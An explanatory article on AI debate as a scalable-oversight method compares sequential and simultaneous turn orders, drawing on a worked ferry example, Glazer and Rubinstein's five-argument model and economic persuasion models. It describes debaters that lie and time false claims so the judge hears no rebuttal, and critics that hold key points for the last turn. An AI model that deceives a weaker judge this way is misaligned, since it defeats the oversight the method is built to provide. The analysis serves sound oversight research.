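# Sequential and Simultaneous Debate Between AI Systems: How Turn Order Affects Whether Rebuttal Helps a Judge Find the Truth

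## What each debater can see, and why it might matter

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers a person cannot easily check. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which side is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes it as a training method in which a system debates copies of itself many times and learns whatever makes the judge pick its side.

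Whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for instance, ask a judge model for eight separate verdicts on each debate. If six of the eight go to one debater, it receives a reward of 0.75 and its opponent receives 0.25. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model and not a person scores the answers.)

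Researchers deliberately make the judge weaker than the debaters, because the method has to work for supervisors less capable than the systems they supervise. Some pair strong debaters with a smaller judge model. Others create an information asymmetry by letting the debaters read a source that the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and some short verbatim quotations. The choice between these set-ups affects how a debater can rebut a false claim. A debater with certified quotations can cite a line the judge knows to be genuine, but when there is no hidden source, it has to rely on reasoning that the judge may not be able to follow.

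Debate rests on the hope that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. If so, training debaters to win should teach them not to make claims that their opponents can refute in front of the judge. But an opponent can refute a claim only if it has read the claim and still has a speech left in which to answer it, and both conditions depend on the turn order.

### The turn orders

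A language model works from the text in its prompt, so an experimenter sets the turn order by choosing how much of the transcript each debater receives before it writes. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) gives the two standard definitions. A round is one speech from each debater. In simultaneous debate, each debater sees only the speeches from earlier rounds. In sequential debate, the second speaker also sees the first speaker's speech from the same round. The speeches in a simultaneous round can be written at different times, as long as neither debater sees the other's speech before writing its own.

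Michael and colleagues used a mixed form. Their debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then the judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge chose to stop.

Proposer-critic debate begins with a piece of work to assess. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer generates a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge rules on the solution. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026, the critic sees the solution and writes a critique. In a longer variant, the proposer then gets a rebuttal, a speech that answers a particular argument the opponent has already made. They label these AB and ABA, after the order of speakers. Later speeches in a proposer-critic debate don't have to be sequential, though. Elasky and colleagues' critic reads the proposer's answer first, but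 the two rounds of speeches that follow are simultaneous.

### One dispute in each form

Suppose the question is whether a ferry left harbour before a storm warning. Both debaters can read the harbour log, but the judge cannot. According to the log, the crew raised the car ramp at 14:05, the ferry left at 14:10 and the warning came at 14:40, all by the clock in the harbour office. The truth-teller, the debater arguing for the correct answer, has to defend "before", and the liar has to defend "after". The liar could falsely claim that cars were still driving aboard at 14:40, or that the office clock ran an hour slow and the ferry really left at 15:10. The ramp entry rebuts the first claim. The second fails because the same clock timed the warning, so correcting it would move both times by an hour and the ferry would still have left first.

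In a two-round simultaneous version of this debate, the truth-teller opens with the two times, 14:10 and 14:40, while the liar opens with the cars. In the second round, the truth-teller cites the ramp entry, while the liar, which has read the 14:10 figure, brings up the slow clock. The debate then ends, so the judge has heard an answer to the claim about the cars but not to the claim about the clock.

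If the debate is sequential and the liar speaks second, it reads the truth-teller's times before its first speech and can challenge the clock immediately. The truth-teller replies that the same clock timed the warning. The liar then uses its last speech to make its claim about the cars. The truth-teller could rebut that claim with the ramp entry, but it has no speech left. If the liar speaks first instead, it opens with the cars, and the truth-teller answers with the ramp entry. The liar then challenges the clock, and the truth-teller still has a speech in which to answer that too.

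In the mixed form, the openings are the same as in the simultaneous debate, but the order of the replies matters. If the truth-teller replies first, it rebuts the claim about the cars, and the liar then makes the claim about the clock, which goes unchallenged. If the liar replies first, the truth-teller can rebut both claims in its closing speech.

In proposer-critic debate, whether a second speech by the proposer helps the judge depends on whether the proposer is right. Suppose the proposer is right and the critic falsely claims that the clock was slow. Under AB, the judge decides without hearing a reply, whereas under ABA the proposer can rebut the claim. Now suppose the proposer is wrong and relies on the cars, and the critic cites the ramp entry. Under AB, the debate ends there, which is a good outcome. Under ABA, the proposer uses its second speech to claim that the clock was slow, and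 the critic can't reply.

### Counting the chances to rebut

A debater can rebut only after seeing a speech from its opponent. In a simultaneous debate of *n* rounds, neither side can rebut in its opening speech, so each has *n* − 1 chances. In a sequential debate, the first speaker also has *n* − 1 chances, but the second has *n* because it sees the first speaker's opening before writing its own.

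| Turn order | Chances to rebut | *n* = 1 | *n* = 3 | Speeches with no possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | *n* − 1 for each side | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | Both final speeches |
| Sequential | *n* − 1 for the first speaker, *n* for the second | 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | The second speaker's final speech |
| Mixed | *n* − 1 for each side | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | The second speaker's final speech (both speeches if *n* = 1) |

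Switching from simultaneous to sequential turns therefore adds exactly one chance for rebuttal, however long the debate. A three-round debate has five chances instead of four. A one-round debate has one instead of none, because in the simultaneous version the debaters give only opening statements. Kenton and colleagues used the one-round simultaneous format in 2024 to rank debaters by persuasiveness, so the debaters in those matches never responded to each other's arguments.

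A debater may also have the chance to rebut and not take it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) limits each speech to 150 words, so addressing the opponent's errors leaves a debater fewer words for its own case.

### Two opposed expectations

The argument for letting debaters see more is that errors are specific. A truth-teller that has read the lie can point to the false step, while one that hasn't can only state its own case. Kenton and colleagues, in the 2026 work, give this as the intuition for adding turns, since each turn is a chance to expose a flaw that the judge would have missed.

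But the liar reads the transcript too. In the ferry dispute, it brought up the slow clock only after the truth-teller had committed to 14:10. A liar that speaks second can see the evidence first and choose a falsehood consistent with it. If it also speaks last, it can choose one that its opponent will have no chance to challenge. In a small image-guessing game, Irving and colleagues found that the liar did much worse when it had to declare its false answer at the start and stick to it.

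Timing can also distort honest play. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post comparing AI debate with the rules of American policy debate, describes critic models that save their most valuable critique for the final turn. The critique may be sound, but the judge has to assess it without hearing a rebuttal.

These expectations do not strictly contradict each other. Seeing the opponent's speech can help both the honest and the dishonest debater, and which one gains more depends on whether it is easier to expose a lie than to tailor one. This is close to the original claim about lying and refuting, but adds speaking order. Irving and colleagues saw that moving first might be an advantage or a disadvantage. They listed simultaneous moves among the remedies, but warned that the resulting game might be noisier or harder to learn.

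### What changes along with visibility

Experiments seldom vary only what each debater can see. The number of speeches and who speaks last tend to change too. Sequential debate has the same number of speeches as simultaneous debate, but it lets the second speaker see the first speech and also gives it the last word. Going from AB to ABA adds a speech and gives the last word to the proposer instead of the critic. If accuracy rises after such a change, the rise alone cannot show which part of the change caused it.

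The most common comparison condition in this field, consultancy, is coarser still. A single model argues to the judge with no opponent, and half the time it argues for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a model can learn to sound right to people who cannot check it. To keep the amount of argument equal, they doubled the consultant's length limits, and Khan and colleagues likewise give the consultant 300 words per speech and each debater 150. But consultancy still removes the opposing case, so a gap between debate and consultancy might come from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal.

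Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, come closer to isolating the effect of rebuttal with what they call double consultancy. Two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and the judge reads all four speeches together. Their debates also have four speeches, so the main remaining difference is whether the two sides can respond to each other. The match is still imperfect, because they trained the consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent and the debaters to beat an opponent.

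Reading order is a further complication, because the judge has to read one speech before the other even when the debaters wrote them at the same time. In the experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the proposer and critic write their rebuttals simultaneously, but the critic's always appears second. Khan and colleagues found strong position biases in model judges and had them judge each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped. That works for simultaneous speeches, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that it cannot work for sequential ones, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers. So if the second speaker in a sequential debate wins too often, the cause could be the extra rebuttal, the fact that nobody answers the second speaker's last speech, or the judge's bias toward whatever it read last.

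### Three measures of a debate

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge reaches the correct verdict. Khan and colleagues compute it from debates between two copies of the same model, so that a difference in skill does not blur the result. Win rate is the share of debates that a given debater or speaking position wins, whatever the truth. The truth-teller's advantage is how much more often a debater wins when assigned the correct answer than when assigned the wrong one. (Khan and colleagues express it as a gap in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess, and not as a difference between percentages.)

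Win rates can change without any change in the judge's accuracy. For example, if the truth-teller wins 70% of debates from either position under a simultaneous protocol, and occupies each position equally often, then each position wins half the time. If the truth-teller instead wins 85% of debates when it speaks second and 55% when it speaks first under a sequential protocol, accuracy is still 70%, but the second speaker wins 65% of debates. Accuracy can also change while win rates stay the same. Two copies of one model that swap sides will each win half their debates whether the judge is right 55% of the time or 95%.

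Accuracy and the truth-teller's advantage are harder to separate. Suppose a debater wins a share *p* of its debates when it defends the correct answer and *q* when it defends the wrong one, so that its advantage is *p* − *q*. If it defends each equally often, the judge is right in a share (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2 of the debates. This is one half plus half the advantage, so either figure can be calculated from the other.

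A judge's accuracy does not measure how much being right helps a debater when right and wrong answers are not equally common, as in proposer-critic debate. If a proposer is right 75% of the time, a judge that accepts every solution is 75% accurate, even though being right gives the proposer no advantage. A judge that accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones is also 75% accurate, but being right raises the proposer's chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues' main measure is a score that averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, rather than plain accuracy.

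The distinction already affects how researchers design experiments. Carro and colleagues (2025) found a bias towards the second speaker in debates on moral and other subjective questions. These questions had no agreed answer, so the study could measure win rates but not accuracy. The follow-up, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), cites that bias as the reason for using only simultaneous debate. It used factual questions, so it could measure accuracy.

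## Glazer and Rubinstein's five-argument debate, where the best rules are sequential

In the ferry dispute, turn order mattered because the liar could make up a claim when nobody had a speech left to answer it. Turn order can also matter when debaters cannot make anything up. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study debaters who can show only true evidence but choose which evidence to show. They ask how a judge should run such a debate to reach the wrong verdict as rarely as possible. Their model comes from economics and predates the proposal for AI debate by 17 years. It is small enough that we can count every error under each turn order.

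### Five reports and room for two

In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, two television channels compete on five weekdays, and for each day an expert has written a report naming the better channel. The judge (the "listener" in their paper) wants to pick the channel that was better on most days but has read none of the reports. Both debaters have read all five. Debater 1 argues for channel 1 and debater 2 for channel 2, regardless of which is better.

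The formal model has five "aspects", each with the value 1 or 2, and a "state" is a list of the five values. In the state (1,1,2,2,1), channel 1 was better on Monday, Tuesday and Friday, so channel 1 is the correct answer. Of the 2⁵ = 32 states, 20 split three days to two.

Each argument consists of a debater showing the judge one report that favours its own channel. The debater cannot lie, concede a day or do anything else. The whole debate is limited to two arguments. If three were allowed, there would be no problem to solve, because the judge could ask debater 1 for three favourable reports and rule for channel 1 if it produced them.

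The judge announces two rules before the debate. The procedural rule fixes who speaks, in what order, and how many reports each debater shows. The persuasion rule fixes which combinations of reports win. The debaters then play as well as they can. An error is a state in which the wrong channel wins. If the debaters' best play leaves the verdict to chance, the state counts as a fraction of an error, equal to the probability that the wrong channel wins. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein's later note on the same model, makes all 32 states equally likely, so the error rate is the number of errors divided by 32.

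A judge that always picked channel 1 would make 16 errors. Counting the reports is hardly better when each debater shows one. The count is tied at one each in every state except the two unanimous ones, and a judge that settled those 30 ties by coin toss would make 15 errors on average, whether the debaters spoke simultaneously or in turn. To do better, the judge has to treat some reports as stronger than others, even though each counts for exactly one day.

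### One speaker: four errors

Suppose only debater 1 speaks, and it shows two reports. If the judge accepts any two, debater 1 wins wrongly in all ten states where it has exactly two days. The best rule accepts two reports only if they come from the same group, either Monday to Wednesday or Thursday and Friday. A debater with three days can always meet this rule, because at least two of them must fall in the same group. A debater with only two days wins wrongly when both fall in one group, which happens in four states: (1,1,2,2,2), (1,2,1,2,2), (2,1,1,2,2) and (2,2,2,1,1). The error rate is 12.5%.

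Each accepted pair causes one error, but dropping a pair can add more errors than it removes. If the judge stops accepting Monday with Tuesday, one error is removed but two are added, because debater 1 can no longer win when it has Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, or Monday, Tuesday and Friday. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no choice of pairs produces fewer than four errors.

### Both at once: five errors

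Now each debater shows one report without seeing the other's choice. An optimal rule arranges the days in a circle, so that Friday is next to Monday, and debater 2 wins if and only if its day is next to debater 1's.

In (1,1,2,2,2), debater 1 can show Monday or Tuesday. Debater 2, the truth-teller, can beat Monday with Friday and Tuesday with Wednesday, but it must choose before it knows which one it needs, so it loses half the time. In (1,1,2,1,2), debater 1 is the truth-teller. Its Monday loses to Friday, its Tuesday loses to Wednesday and its Thursday loses to both, so it plays Monday or Tuesday and wins only if debater 2 guesses wrong, which happens half the time. Five states work like the first example and five like the second. The judge therefore errs half the time in ten of the 32 states, an overall error rate of 15.6%.

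Glazer and Rubinstein count guaranteed wins to prove that no simultaneous rule does better. An argument guarantees a win only if it beats everything the opponent can show. If it beats exactly two days, it guarantees a win in only one of the 20 close states, the one where the opponent has those two days. If it beats three, it guarantees three deserved wins and one undeserved win. The judge cannot strengthen every argument, because each pairing that one debater wins is lost by the other. Errors are fewest when each of the ten possible arguments, five per debater, beats exactly two days. That settles ten of the close states and leaves the other ten to chance.

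### In turn: three errors

In the sequential version, debater 2 sees debater 1's report before replying with one of its own. The following rule is optimal:

| Debater 1 shows | Replies that defeat it | Days debater 1 needs to be sure of winning this way |
|---|---|---|
| Monday (1) | Tuesday | Monday, Tuesday |
| Tuesday (2) | Wednesday or Friday | Tuesday, Wednesday, Friday |
| Wednesday (3) | Thursday | Wednesday, Thursday |
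| Thursday (4) | Tuesday or Friday | Tuesday, Thursday, Friday |
| Friday (5) | Monday or Thursday | Monday, Thursday, Friday |

The last column follows from the second. If debater 1 owns every day that could defeat its opening, the opening is safe, because debater 2 has none of those days to show.

In the case (2,1,1,2,1), debater 1 has Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday and ought to win. Debater 1 opens with Tuesday. Only Wednesday or Friday would defeat Tuesday, and debater 2 has neither, so channel 1 wins. Debater 1 has to choose its opening well, because if it had opened with Wednesday, debater 2 would have answered with Thursday and won.

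The rule picks the wrong winner in three states, an error rate of 9.4%. In two of them, debater 1 wins with a minority of the arguments. In (1,1,2,2,2), debater 1 opens with Monday and debater 2 cannot answer with Tuesday. In (2,2,1,1,2), debater 1 opens with Wednesday and debater 2 cannot answer with Thursday. In the third state, (1,2,1,2,1), debater 1 has the majority but loses, because debater 2 can answer Monday with Tuesday, and either Wednesday or Friday with Thursday.

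Three is also the fewest errors any sequential rule can make. Debater 1 has five possible openings, so the last column can hold at most five sets of days. A three-day set lets debater 1 win with one of the ten possible three-day majorities, and never with a minority. A two-day set covers three of those majorities, but it also lets debater 1 win when it has those two days and no others. (A one-day set would be worse, with five undeserved wins.) The judge's options are then:

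| Two-day sets in the rule | Undeserved wins | Three-day majorities covered, at most | Majorities missed, at least | Errors, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 or more | 3 or more | 10 | 0 | 3 |

A single speaker cannot use three-day sets because it can make only two reports. Debater 2's reply makes these sets usable, because when debater 2 fails to produce Wednesday or Friday, the judge learns about both days without being shown either.

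Letting debater 2 see the opening isn't enough by itself to reduce the errors. Suppose the judge keeps the circle rule from the simultaneous debate and only the order changes. In (1,1,2,2,2), debater 2 no longer has to guess, so the truth-teller always wins. In (1,1,2,1,2), debater 2 doesn't have to guess either, but it is defending the wrong channel. Five states stop producing half-errors and five others become full errors, so the total is still five, while debater 2's win rate rises from 50% to 66%. Seeing the opening helps whoever speaks second, right or wrong, and the total falls to three only when the judge also adopts a rule that suits the new order.

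In the reading-group slides *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, Blanchenay (2010) suggests that taking turns makes it easier for the debater who is right to "corner" its opponent. But with a poorly chosen persuasion rule, the debater who is wrong can corner its opponent just as easily.

### What a reply gives away

Suppose debater 1 opens with Tuesday and debater 2 answers with Monday. Debater 2 had seen the opening and knew that showing Wednesday or Friday would win, but it showed neither. The judge can conclude that Wednesday and Friday also went to channel 1, which gives channel 1 three of the five days. In a simultaneous debate, the same pair of reports would not support this conclusion, because debater 2 would not have known which day it had to rebut, and might have had Wednesday but guessed wrong.

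Sometimes the evidence is weaker. If debater 1 opens with Monday and the reply is Wednesday, four states fit what the judge has heard, given how the debaters play, and channel 1 has the majority in three of them. If the reply is Tuesday, five states fit and channel 1 has the majority in only one. In both cases the rule picks the channel more likely to have the majority, which is channel 1 in the first (75%) and channel 2 in the second (80%). Glazer and Rubinstein use these cases to show that the rule does not depend on the judge's promise to follow it, since a judge free to reconsider after the debate would have no reason to rule differently.

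The strength of a report therefore depends on which report it answers. Thursday and Friday defeat each other, while neither Monday nor Wednesday defeats the other. No ranking of the days from strong to weak could produce this pattern. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains at least one pair of arguments in which neither is a good enough answer to the other.

To see whether people read replies this way, Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the student has time to cite one improvement, in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of a second group of 62 chose Brussels. Nearby cities might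 have related school systems, so a third question used the television reports, where one day's result is not evidence about another's. About 69% of 58 students answered a Tuesday report with Wednesday's rather than Thursday's.

Glazer and Rubinstein interpret a reply that skips Wednesday as an admission that Wednesday went the other way. The students' choices fit that interpretation, but the experiment measured only which reply seemed more persuasive, not whether judges who read such replies reach the right verdict more often.

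### Rules that people could use

The optimal sequential rule is hard to defend in plain words, since there is no obvious reason why Friday should defeat Tuesday but not Monday. Glazer and Rubinstein accept that nobody argues under such rules, and they examine what happens when the judge interprets replies in a more ordinary way.

In one equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, the debaters go through the week in order. Debater 1 shows the first day that favours channel 1, and debater 2 shows the first later day that favours channel 2. The judge infers that each skipped day favours the opponent of the debater who skipped it, counts the days it knows about and rules for the channel with more, with ties going to channel 1. The judge is wrong in seven of the 32 states, or 21.9%. In (1,1,2,2,2), for example, debater 1 shows Monday and debater 2 shows Wednesday. The judge correctly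 infers that Tuesday favours channel 1 and rules for channel 1 by two days to one, although channel 2 has three of the five days. Debater 1 wins whenever Monday favours channel 1, because even if debater 2 answers with Tuesday, the count is only tied. The rebuttal therefore has no effect on the verdict in half of the states.

The judge could also use familiar categories. Bangkok and Manila are in the Far East, while Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels are not. If the rules can refer only to these two groups, the best sequential rule is that debater 2 must answer a Far Eastern city with another, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. This rule also makes seven errors. Six occur when debater 1 has one Far Eastern city and two others. Debater 1 then has the majority, but debater 2 has a city in each group and can answer any city debater 1 names. The seventh occurs when debater 1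 has only the two Far Eastern cities.

A single speaker does much better with the same two categories, making four errors under the optimal one-speaker rule already described, "Show me two cities from the same group." Adding a reply cuts the errors from four to three if the judge can use the full table, but replacing the second argument with a reply raises them to seven if the judge has only two categories.

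The later note examines other vocabularies, all with sequential debate. If the aspects are arranged in a line and debater 2 must reply with a neighbouring aspect, there are five errors. If they form two pairs and a single aspect, and the rules cannot distinguish between the pairs, there are six. If they are ranked and the reply must come from higher up, there are ten. Under the ranking, debater 1 wins exactly when the top aspect favours it, so the judge would do as well by asking about that aspect alone. None of these rules beats the best simultaneous debate, and only the neighbour rule equals it. The advantage of taking turns depends on a judge that can interpret replies precisely.

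### Listing three and refuting one

A different sequential procedure makes no errors. Debater 1 lists three days it claims favour channel 1, without showing any reports. Debater 2 wins if and only if it can show that one of those days favoured channel 2.

If channel 1 has the majority, debater 1 truthfully lists three of its own days, and debater 2 has no report that refutes the list. If channel 2 has the majority, any list of three includes at least one false entry, and debater 2 can produce the report that refutes it. The judge reaches the correct verdict in all 32 states after checking at most one report.

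Glazer and Rubinstein give this mechanism only a few lines because it breaks their restriction that debaters can only show evidence. Yet it is the closest of their procedures to AI debate as Irving and colleagues imagined it. Debater 1 can lie, the claim is too large for the judge to check in full, and the opponent directs the judge to the one part worth checking.

It also depends entirely on turn order. Suppose debater 2 had to pick a report before seeing the list. If debater 1 had only two days, it would list both plus one of the other three, and debater 2 would find the false entry a third of the time. Adding up the states in which debater 1 has two days, one or none gives about 9.6 expected errors, or 30%. When debater 2 sees the list first, there are no errors. Unlike under the circle rule, seeing the list helps debater 2 only when debater 2 is right, because otherwise the list has no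 false entry to find.

Allowing concessions has a similar effect. Suppose debaters still cannot lie, but debater 1 may open by admitting that a given day went to channel 2. It then has ten possible openings instead of five, so the judge can attach one three-day majority to each and no longer needs the two-day sets that let debater 1 win when it should have lost. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a rule of this kind that also makes no errors.

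### What changes when debaters can lie

The ban on lying is the assumption that AI debaters most plainly break. Glazer and Rubinstein justify it by saying that debaters may be afraid of getting caught, or that an argument may require hard proof, such as a witness in court. But a language model can assert anything. Under the optimal sequential rule, every opening has some reply that defeats it, so a second speaker that could falsely claim the day required for that reply would win in all 32 states. The judge would then be right half the time, the same as with no debate.

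Certified quotations restore part of the assumption, although a debater can still misdescribe what a genuine line means. When there is no hidden source, as in a dispute over a proof or a program, the list-and-refute mechanism is a better guide than the reply table. But the mechanism works only if the opponent can find the false step and the judge can recognise that the refutation is sound.

The model also assumes, generously, that both debaters know every fact and play perfectly, and that the judge knows there are five pieces of evidence of equal weight and applies its rule without mistakes. An AI judge that loses track of which debater had to answer which argument would be closer to the judge with two categories than to the one with the full table. Some economic models with different assumptions about evidence or the judge favour simultaneous speech.

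Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, also leave out lies, but for a reason that depends on turn order. If the opponent can point out a lie, and the judge can test the claim and penalise it, a debater does not benefit from lying. They note that this does not deter lies in the last speech.

Their judge is also more naive than Glazer and Rubinstein's. The debaters take turns revealing true features of the world, and the judge updates on each one as if nobody had selected it. The second speaker then always does at least as well as it would have done speaking first, because it can choose each feature after seeing what the other side has just revealed. Suppose the debaters are arguing over a probability, and the judge ends at 0.7 when the debater arguing for a high answer speaks second, but at 0.3 when it speaks first. Any answer between 0.3 and 0.7 is then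 a good one for a debater to give, so the error can reach at least 0.2, half of the gap, wherever the truth lies.

Kovařík and Carey infer from this that if reversing the order makes a large difference to who wins, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Getting the same result in both orders does not show that the debate is tracking the truth, however. They also describe questions where the truth-teller needs one more speech than it has, and the judge reaches the same wrong answer in either order. If the pieces of evidence are independent and the judge only adds up their weights, the order makes no difference. This matches the television example, where the judge who only counted reports did equally badly either way.

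### Larger debates

Glazer and Rubinstein's debate is very small, with five aspects and two arguments, and little of the later work on larger debates compares turn orders. In *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, Chevaleyre and Maudet study many more aspects but only one speaker. In their experiments with 21 aspects and three arguments, a rule that divided the aspects into seven groups of three and required the speaker to present a whole group had an error rate of 21%. They leave sequential debate for future work, so it remains unclear whether a reply still helps the judge more than an extra argument from the same speaker when so much evidence is left unseen.

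Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, show that simultaneous debate can be very accurate when the contest is more lopsided than three to two. In their example, one economist has 32 supporting historical cases and the other has 8, and each presents four at once. Beforehand, the judge randomly picks many sets of four cases and announces that these will count for more. The economist with more cases can form far more sets, so is more likely to have one that the judge picked. If each economist knows which cases the other could cite, such a rule picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

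That knowledge partly substitutes for seeing the opponent's speech in a sequential debate, since a debater can prepare for whatever the other might present. Without it, the guarantee is much weaker. If the right side has 10,000 possible arguments and the wrong side has 100, the wrong side still wins about 1 time in 101 under a random ranking of the arguments. In general, the error may shrink only in inverse proportion to the ratio of right-side to wrong-side arguments, whereas with shared knowledge it can shrink faster than any inverse power of that ratio.

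These rules are even less natural than Glazer and Rubinstein's. Written out, the economists' rule would be a table with about 65 million rows and as many columns. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently for large debates.

A sequential debate fits into their framework if one treats debater 2's whole plan, with a reply for every possible opening, as a single move. The judge hears only the reply to the opening that debater 1 made, so it cannot reward or punish debater 2 for the replies it would have given to other openings. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether their error bounds hold under that restriction.

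## Economic models in which simultaneous speech reveals more

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the judge made three errors under the best sequential rule and five under the best simultaneous one. But that judge heard only two arguments, both certain to be true. Other economists have studied speakers who can produce as much evidence as they like, or who can prove nothing. In some of these models, the judge learns more if the speakers cannot hear each other.

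In most of these models, the judge chooses an action, such as how strictly to regulate car emissions, instead of picking a winner. Each speaker cares which action the judge chooses, and their interests can overlap, unlike those of two debaters competing for a verdict.

### Speakers who can produce any evidence

In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) take their example from a lawsuit over admissions at Harvard. Each side hired an economist, and the two economists analysed the same data, reached opposite conclusions and released rebuttals to each other's reports.

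In the model, each speaker designs a test and the judge sees the result. The test can be conclusive, useless or anything in between. The speaker chooses it before anyone knows the result, and cannot hide or alter that result afterwards. In the sequential version, each speaker sees the tests that earlier speakers chose and can add to them.

Li and Norman prove that, for almost all preferences, sequential speech is never more informative to the judge than simultaneous speech. If the question has more than two possible answers, the two orders may reveal different things, so that neither is more informative overall. If it has only two, simultaneous speech is at least as informative. In the abstract, Li and Norman make the stronger claim that sequential persuasion is "always less informative" in the two-answer case, but their proposition allows the two to be equally informative.

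Simultaneous debate can leave the judge in doubt only if no speaker would gain by adding evidence. In sequential debate, an early speaker who would gain from adding evidence if the debate stopped there may still withhold it because of what a later speaker would add in response. Sequential debate can therefore leave the judge in more kinds of doubt.

The smallest example has two speakers and two possible answers. Suppose the judge starts out 75% sure that a statement is true. If speaker 1 were alone, it would choose a test that was equally likely to leave the judge certain that the statement is true or only 50% sure. Speaker 2 is content to leave the judge two-thirds sure, but not 50% sure.

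If speaker 2 goes last, speaker 1 gives up its preferred test. Whenever that test left the judge at 50%, speaker 2 would add a test of its own, which would prove the statement false a quarter of the time and raise the judge to two-thirds otherwise. Speaker 1 would rather avoid this, so it chooses a weaker test that makes the judge certain the statement is true a quarter of the time and leaves the judge at two-thirds otherwise. Speaker 2 then adds nothing, and the judge learns less than it would have from speaker 1 alone.

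If speaker 1 goes last, the judge learns everything. Speaker 2 would like to leave the judge's belief at two-thirds, but speaker 1 would then add a test that moved it to either 50% or certainty. Because 50% is the worst outcome for speaker 2, speaker 2 reveals the truth at the start. Simultaneous speech also reveals the truth, because it reveals at least as much as either order. In this example, taking turns therefore reveals less than simultaneous speech only when speaker 2 goes last.

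Li and Norman prove that, in this model, giving a speaker another turn before its last one does not change which beliefs the judge can end up with. The extra turn can matter only for the opening speaker, who gets to choose among those beliefs. A speaker can reveal in its last speech anything it could have revealed earlier, because the model does not limit how much a speech can convey. They conclude that strategy alone cannot explain why courts allow several rounds of rebuttal. The explanation must involve something the model leaves out, such as a limit on how much one argument can convey or a difference in what the speakers know.

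The ranking also requires that speakers in the simultaneous version can design tests that build on each other's, as two economists can when they analyse the same data. Li and Norman show that if each speaker has to gather evidence independently, or if the speakers randomise, sequential speech can reveal more than some simultaneous equilibria.

Another doubt is whether speakers would reveal everything under simultaneous disclosure, even where full disclosure is an equilibrium. If one speaker is going to reveal the whole truth, the other gains nothing by hiding part of it, so full disclosure can be an equilibrium even when both would prefer to hide. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, find that simultaneous disclosure allows this outcome and sequential disclosure generally does not. But Li and Norman report that Hu and Sobel consider the outcome implausible,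 because it relies on strategies that the speakers have reason to abandon.

### Experts who can prove nothing

Economists call unverifiable claims "cheap talk". In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), two experts know the right action and the judge does not. Each expert wants an action somewhat above or below the right one. They speak in turn, and after hearing both, the judge takes the action that seems best. No equilibrium of this debate reveals the truth in every case.

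To see why, suppose the right action is a number from 0 to 100. Expert 1 always wants 10 more than that number, and expert 2 always wants 10 less. Say the right number is 50 and expert 1, speaking first, claims it is 55.

If the right number is 50 and expert 1 says 55, expert 2 will want to object, because it wants 40. The judge can believe an objection only if expert 2 would gain nothing by making it against a true claim. If 55 were right, expert 2 would want 45, so it would gain by lowering the judge's action to anything between 35 and 55. An objection is therefore credible only if it lowers the action to 35 or less. Expert 2 still objects, because 35 is closer to 40 than 55 is. Expert 1 wanted 60 but gets 35, so it would have done better to say 50.

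Now suppose the right number is 5 and expert 1 claims 10. A credible objection would have to lower the action to −10, which is off the scale, so expert 2 has no credible reply and the exaggeration succeeds. The more biased expert 2 is, the larger the range where this happens. If expert 2 wanted 50 less than the right number, it would have no credible objection to any claim. This fits a finding in Krishna and Morgan (1999), an earlier version of the paper, that a second expert adds nothing if the one who speaks last is an extremist.

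Now suppose the experts report at the same time, and the right number is still 5. Expert 1 says 10 and expert 2 says 5. The judge doesn't know which of them is lying, but can deter both possible lies by responding to the mismatch with 30. Expert 1 wanted 15, and the 5 it would have got by telling the truth is closer to that than 30 is. If the right number were 10, expert 2 would not want to cause the same mismatch by saying 5, because it would get 30 when it wanted 0.

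Comparing the reports stops working once expert 2 hears the first one. Expert 2 can either say 5, which makes the judge choose 30, or repeat the lie and get 10, so it repeats the lie. The threat of 30 worked only because expert 2 did not know the reports would differ and so could not prevent it.

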